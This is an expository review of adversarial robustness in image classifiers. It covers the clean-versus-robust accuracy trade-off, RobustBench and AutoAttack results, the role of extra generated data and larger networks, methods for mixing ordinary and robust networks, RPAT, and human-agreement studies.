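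The same analysis offers another explanation for recognizable gradients. For small budgets, and assuming that the classifier is less confident in the correct class than it should be, SCORE is approximately the ordinary error plus

2ε · E‖∇q_y(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖

where q_y and f_y are the true and predicted probabilities of the most likely class. Lowering SCORE therefore moves the classifier's gradient towards the gradient of the true probability, which should point towards real features of the class. If training continues until R is below C, SCORE can rise again and the two gradients may move apart. This would fit the rise and fall in gradient alignment that Srinivas and colleagues measured, but nobody has shown that their peak occurs where R reaches C.

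### Which costs would remain with unlimited data

The explanations differ in what would have to change for the cost to disappear:

| Explanation | Source of the cost | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues: useful weak features are easy to reverse | Data | A smaller budget, or strong features that are always right |
| Zhang and colleagues: classes alternate within the budget | Data | A smaller budget |
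| Schmidt and colleagues: robustness needs more examples | Learning | More training data |
| Raghunathan and colleagues: fitting perturbations distorts the rest of the model | Learning | More data, which can be unlabelled |
| Bubeck and Sellke: a small model cannot fit the data smoothly | Learning | A larger model |
| Pang and colleagues: the objective demands constant probabilities | Definition | A target that changes with the image |

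The table lists explanations for the loss of accuracy, so it omits Yang and colleagues' separation result, which is an argument against that loss being inherent in the data.

Several of these causes can operate at once. On CIFAR-10, the large gap in accuracy between training and test images is good evidence that much of the lost accuracy comes from problems in learning. It is harder to determine whether any of the loss is inherent in the data. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust to small perturbations must exist, because people are both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust network would lose that advantage even with unlimited data.

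In principle, larger datasets should show whether the cost is due to learning, because such a cost would shrink as the data grew. The available results are mixed. When Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled CIFAR-10 images, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets.

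Both trends could be part of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues, in which the accuracy lost to robust training first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero if the perturbations are small. If they are large enough to change the true label, some loss of accuracy remains even with unlimited data. A loss that is still growing at the size of today's datasets may therefore not be permanent.

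## How large the accuracy cost is and how it has been reduced

On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks now classify clean images only a few points less accurately than ordinary networks of similar design. They still misclassify about a quarter of the images under attack, and the loss in clean accuracy is much larger on datasets with more classes. Much of the progress since 2018 came from training on more images, most of them generated.

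### How RobustBench scores a network

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list the four attacks in AutoAttack:

- **APGD on the cross-entropy loss:** a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD:** the same method, aimed at a chosen wrong class and using a different loss.
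- **FAB:** a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- **Square Attack:** a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

For a true class y and target class t, targeted APGD maximises

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

where z is a logit and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't hide from the attack merely by being very confident, as it can with cross-entropy.

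An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, give a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and two APGD attacks. The network classified 46 of the clean images correctly. The cross-entropy attack caused errors on 19 of these, and the logit-based attack on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 images, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under plain PGD.

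The leaderboard accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation for each image. These rules exclude randomised defences such as the one by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank networks by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

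Such attacks have changed which networks rank highest. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation to an already robust network. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, below that of the original network. RobustBench shows the same reversal for a second CIFAR-10 network and for one on CIFAR-100.

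### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones and leave out the accuracy of ordinary networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The next table combines his ordinary accuracies with the leaderboard's best robust networks. The last column averages the clean accuracy lost by all the robust networks for which he found an ordinary network of exactly the same design:

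| Dataset and budget | Most robust network: clean | Most robust network: robust | Best ordinary network: clean | Average loss at the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

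The ImageNet network in the table uses MeanSparse. Bunzel took its robust accuracy from AutoAttack alone, so a specially designed attack may lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for a Swin-L network without MeanSparse, with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. It tested only 1,000 images, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points.

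Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness. The best ordinary ImageNet network, CoCa, was trained on billions of images, whereas almost all the robust ImageNet networks used only the standard training set. (Bunzel lists CoCa, at 91.0%, among networks without extra data, but he warns that the labels he relied on may be unreliable.) The average losses between networks of the same design are a fairer measure, but they include robust networks from as early as 2018.

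A closer comparison uses two versions of the same design, WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in a basic residual network. In RobustBench, the ordinary version has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, while one adversarially trained version has 92.44% and 67.31%. The loss in clean accuracy is 2.3 points, or 3.6 with Bunzel's figure of 96.0% for the ordinary version. The comparison still favours the robust version, which was trained with 20 million generated images that the ordinary version did not have.

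The table still describes the leaderboard in 2026, though Bunzel found no RobustBench entry from after 2024. The earliest adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 list, from 2018 by Mądry and colleagues, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The best network's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher and its robust accuracy is 29.7 points higher.

### More training images

Most of that gain came before 2025. The leaderboard has several entries for WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network, which makes it possible to see what extra training images contributed:

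| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated by better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, so they give the clearest comparison. Extra real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. The remaining rows come from different papers that also changed other parts of the training.

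Researchers generate images by training a generative model on the dataset and sampling from it, then adversarially train on a mixture of real and generated images. RobustBench does not count the generated images as extra data, because the generator can learn from the original training set alone. The gains therefore suggest that adversarial training on the original images does not use all the information they contain.

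The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images added only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. The 2023 network, which used a better generator and half as many images, gained another 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 4.6 points of robust accuracy.

### Larger networks and pretraining

Making a network larger has mainly improved robust accuracy. Three networks in RobustBench used the same method and the same 100 million generated images:

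- PreActResNet-18: 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.
- WideResNet-28-10: 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy.
- WideResNet-70-16: 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy.

Making the network larger helps less when there are few training images. Without extra data, WideResNet-70-16 had only 0.3 points higher robust accuracy than the smaller WideResNet-34-20, and its clean accuracy was 0.4 points lower. This agrees with the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues, under which the network and the dataset should grow together.

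Pretraining is another way to use more data. A network is trained first on a large dataset and then on the smaller one it will be tested on. A pretrained WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 has 87.11% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy. It has almost the same clean accuracy as Mądry and colleagues' network, but its robust accuracy is 10.9 points higher. The two networks differ in depth and training, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

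Wang and colleagues took pretraining much further with AdvXL, training a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder from a vision–language model like CLIP to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The text encoder stays fixed while the image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image and different lists for the others. The attack perturbs each image to weaken its match with its caption.

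Adversarial training at this scale would normally be too expensive. AdvXL therefore does most of its training on small images with a one-step attack, followed by a short period with full-size images and a three-step attack. Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on a smaller network trained only on ImageNet:

| Training | Computation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
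| Larger images throughout | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Small images, then full-size images | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Small images only | — | 68.5% | 39.3% |

The short final stage was essential for robustness, but making it stronger lowered clean accuracy, as usual. Using one attack step in that stage instead of three gave 75.0% clean accuracy but only 50.6% under PGD.

The billion-parameter network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 under ℓ1 attacks. Bunzel's comparison of 30 ImageNet networks does not include it, so the 62.12% figure understates what adversarial training has achieved with web-scale data.

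### Limiting the margin

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary farther from an image than the perturbation budget requires. If the boundary moves into a region occupied by another class, the network loses clean accuracy without becoming more robust at the tested budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli tried to prevent this with *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, first released in 2021.

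Their method finds an adversarial perturbation δ for an image x and continues in the same direction, for example to x + 2δ. It labels this "helper" image with the class that an ordinary network gives to x + δ, which is often the wrong class. Training encourages the network to keep the original label at x + δ but change it by x + 2δ, so the decision boundary should fall between the two.

With one million generated images, the method gave PreActResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 86.86% and a robust accuracy of 57.09%. Another entry with the same design and number of generated images had 83.53% and 56.66%, so the gain was 3.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.4 in robust accuracy. On WideResNet-28-10, the gains were only 0.8 and 0.2 points.

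The squared-error loss of Pang and colleagues had similarly small effects on these larger networks. With one million generated images, WideResNet-28-10 gained 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. WideResNet-70-16 gained 0.5 points of clean accuracy but lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Another approach keeps an accurate ordinary network and combines its predictions with those of a robust one. If g(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities of the ordinary and robust networks, the mixture is

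p(x) = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

An attacker can usually make the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network gives the correct class a large enough lead m over every other class:

α · m > 1 − α

With α = 0.6, the lead must exceed 0.67. Robust networks often have a smaller lead even on images they classify correctly, so a simple mixture can lose much of its robustness. Increasing α to 0.9 lowers the required lead to 0.11, but the ordinary network then has little influence on clean images.

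Two methods in RobustBench address this. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that chooses α for each image. MixedNUTS needs no further training and instead applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's logits, which increases that network's margin when it is already fairly confident.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
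| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Both mixtures gained about two points of clean accuracy, but adaptive smoothing lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy and MixedNUTS lost 1.0. They are the only robust entries on the CIFAR-10 list with higher clean accuracy than the list's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but each has to run a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16 to classify an image.

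### Robust Perception Adversarial Training

More recent methods try to improve the training objective. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that networks learn hard adversarial examples too well during adversarial training. These are attacked images that still fool the network after training. Most earlier methods emphasized these images on the assumption that the network had not learned enough from them.

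Wang and Liu measured how far the logits moved between each clean CIFAR-10 test image and its perturbed version. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the logits moved farther on images where the prediction was wrong. In an adversarially trained network attacked with PGD, they moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network is already insensitive to these perturbations, and that the real problem is that the decision boundary is too close to the image.

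Their measurement has a simpler explanation. If the correct class leads by 6 and an attack reduces the lead by 3, the prediction stays the same, but if the lead is only 1, a reduction of 2 changes it. Successful attacks can therefore involve smaller reductions just because they tend to occur on images that were already close to the boundary. The measurement doesn't show that too much training on hard examples put the boundary close to those images.

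Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), asks the logits to change at a steady rate between the clean and attacked images. If z(x) is the list of logits, it minimises

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · MSE( [z(x + αδ) − z(x)] / α , [z(x + δ) − z(x + αδ)] / (1 − α) )

MSE is the mean squared difference, λ is the weight of the new term, and α sets an intermediate point, normally halfway between the clean and attacked images. Suppose one logit is 6 at the clean image and 2 at the attacked one. The new term is zero if the logit is 4 at the halfway point, but positive if it is still 5.5 there.

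RPAT penalises curvature along the direction of the attack, whereas TRADES penalises the total change in the output. Wang and Liu also connect their term to a smaller Lipschitz constant, but their bound limits only how much the slope changes along that direction. The term does not penalise a steep but linear change, so the ordinary adversarial loss is still needed to keep the slope small.

They added the term to four existing methods and averaged three runs of each. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

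| Base method | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with RPAT | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% | 75.44% | 46.70% | 47.03% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 84.12% | 47.72% | 48.98% |

MART adds a smoothness penalty that concentrates on misclassified images, and Consistency-AT encourages similar predictions for attacked versions of differently altered copies of an image. RPAT raised both clean and robust accuracy for PGD training and Consistency-AT, but it slightly lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES and lowered the clean accuracy of MART by 2.5 points. The largest gain in clean accuracy was on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where RPAT raised the clean accuracy of Consistency-AT from 46.5% to 49.7% and its robust accuracy from 17.6%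 to 18.8%.

A 2022 entry on RobustBench outperforms the best results from Wang and Liu, which they describe as a new state of the art. Both use WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, but the 2022 entry reached 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy, while Wang and Liu's strongest combination reached 87.57% and 55.79%. The evidence supports RPAT more strongly as a small addition to some training methods than as the best method overall.

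*Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, though again not in every comparison. In one, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 5.09% while clean accuracy fell by 1.41%.

### Whether the gradients stay recognizable

These accuracy gains do not show whether the networks' gradients remain recognizable. RobustBench and VanillaBench compare only accuracies, and all five of Wang and Liu's measures are accuracies or averages of them.

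There is some indirect evidence that extra data is compatible with recognizability. Salvatore and colleagues generated images from networks whose robust accuracies match entries in RobustBench exactly, which makes it possible to add their probable clean accuracies:

| Robust accuracy | Probable clean accuracy | Classes with recognizable images |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | 83.34% | None |
| 60.04% | 88.25% | Dog, horse |
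| 71.07% | 93.27% | Horse, dog, deer |

Higher clean accuracy did not come with less recognizable perturbations in this comparison. The last network was trained on 50 million generated images, but the networks also differ in size, design and robustness, so the result does not isolate the effect of the data.

Mixing could have a different effect. The gradient of the mixture's probability for a class is

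(1 − α) · ∇g + α · ∇h

Suppose α is 0.6 and the ordinary network's gradient is 50 times as long as the robust network's. If the two gradients are at right angles, the ordinary network contributes 99.9% of the squared length of the mixture's gradient, so that gradient would look like noise. The mixture could still be robust, because the ordinary network can never change the mixture's probability by more than 0.4.

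A large-budget attack on a mixture of an ordinary and a robust network might still produce a recognizable image. Once the ordinary network is completely confident in the target class, its gradient is almost zero, so the remaining steps follow the robust network's gradient. If so, the mixture would have unrecognizable gradients on many natural images but recognizable large-budget perturbations, possibly with some added noise. Testing MixedNUTS for both properties would show whether this happens.

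Helper-based training could also bring back some sensitivity to noise-like perturbations, because its helper labels come from an ordinary network. RPAT does not rely directly on an ordinary network in this way, but its logits can change steadily in a direction that means nothing to people.

Tests of robust networks with human participants give further reason for caution. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who altered an image's pixels until two networks classified it differently. People tended to agree with the robust network when only one was robust, but the images were often unrecognizable when both were.

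Reznik and colleagues applied the same idea to four strong ImageNet networks, including the Swin-L with 62.3% robust accuracy. They searched an image generator's outputs, rather than changing pixels freely, for images that two robust networks would confidently assign to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each.

The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50% whatever people saw, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and only one could match. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. So most images were fairly clear to people, yet one of the two robust networks confidently chose the other class.

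Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. Because the images were chosen to make robust networks disagree with one another, these figures probably exaggerate how often such networks disagree with people on ordinary photographs. Still, they show that a robust network can be confident in a class that most people do not see, even when the image comes from a generator trained on natural photographs.
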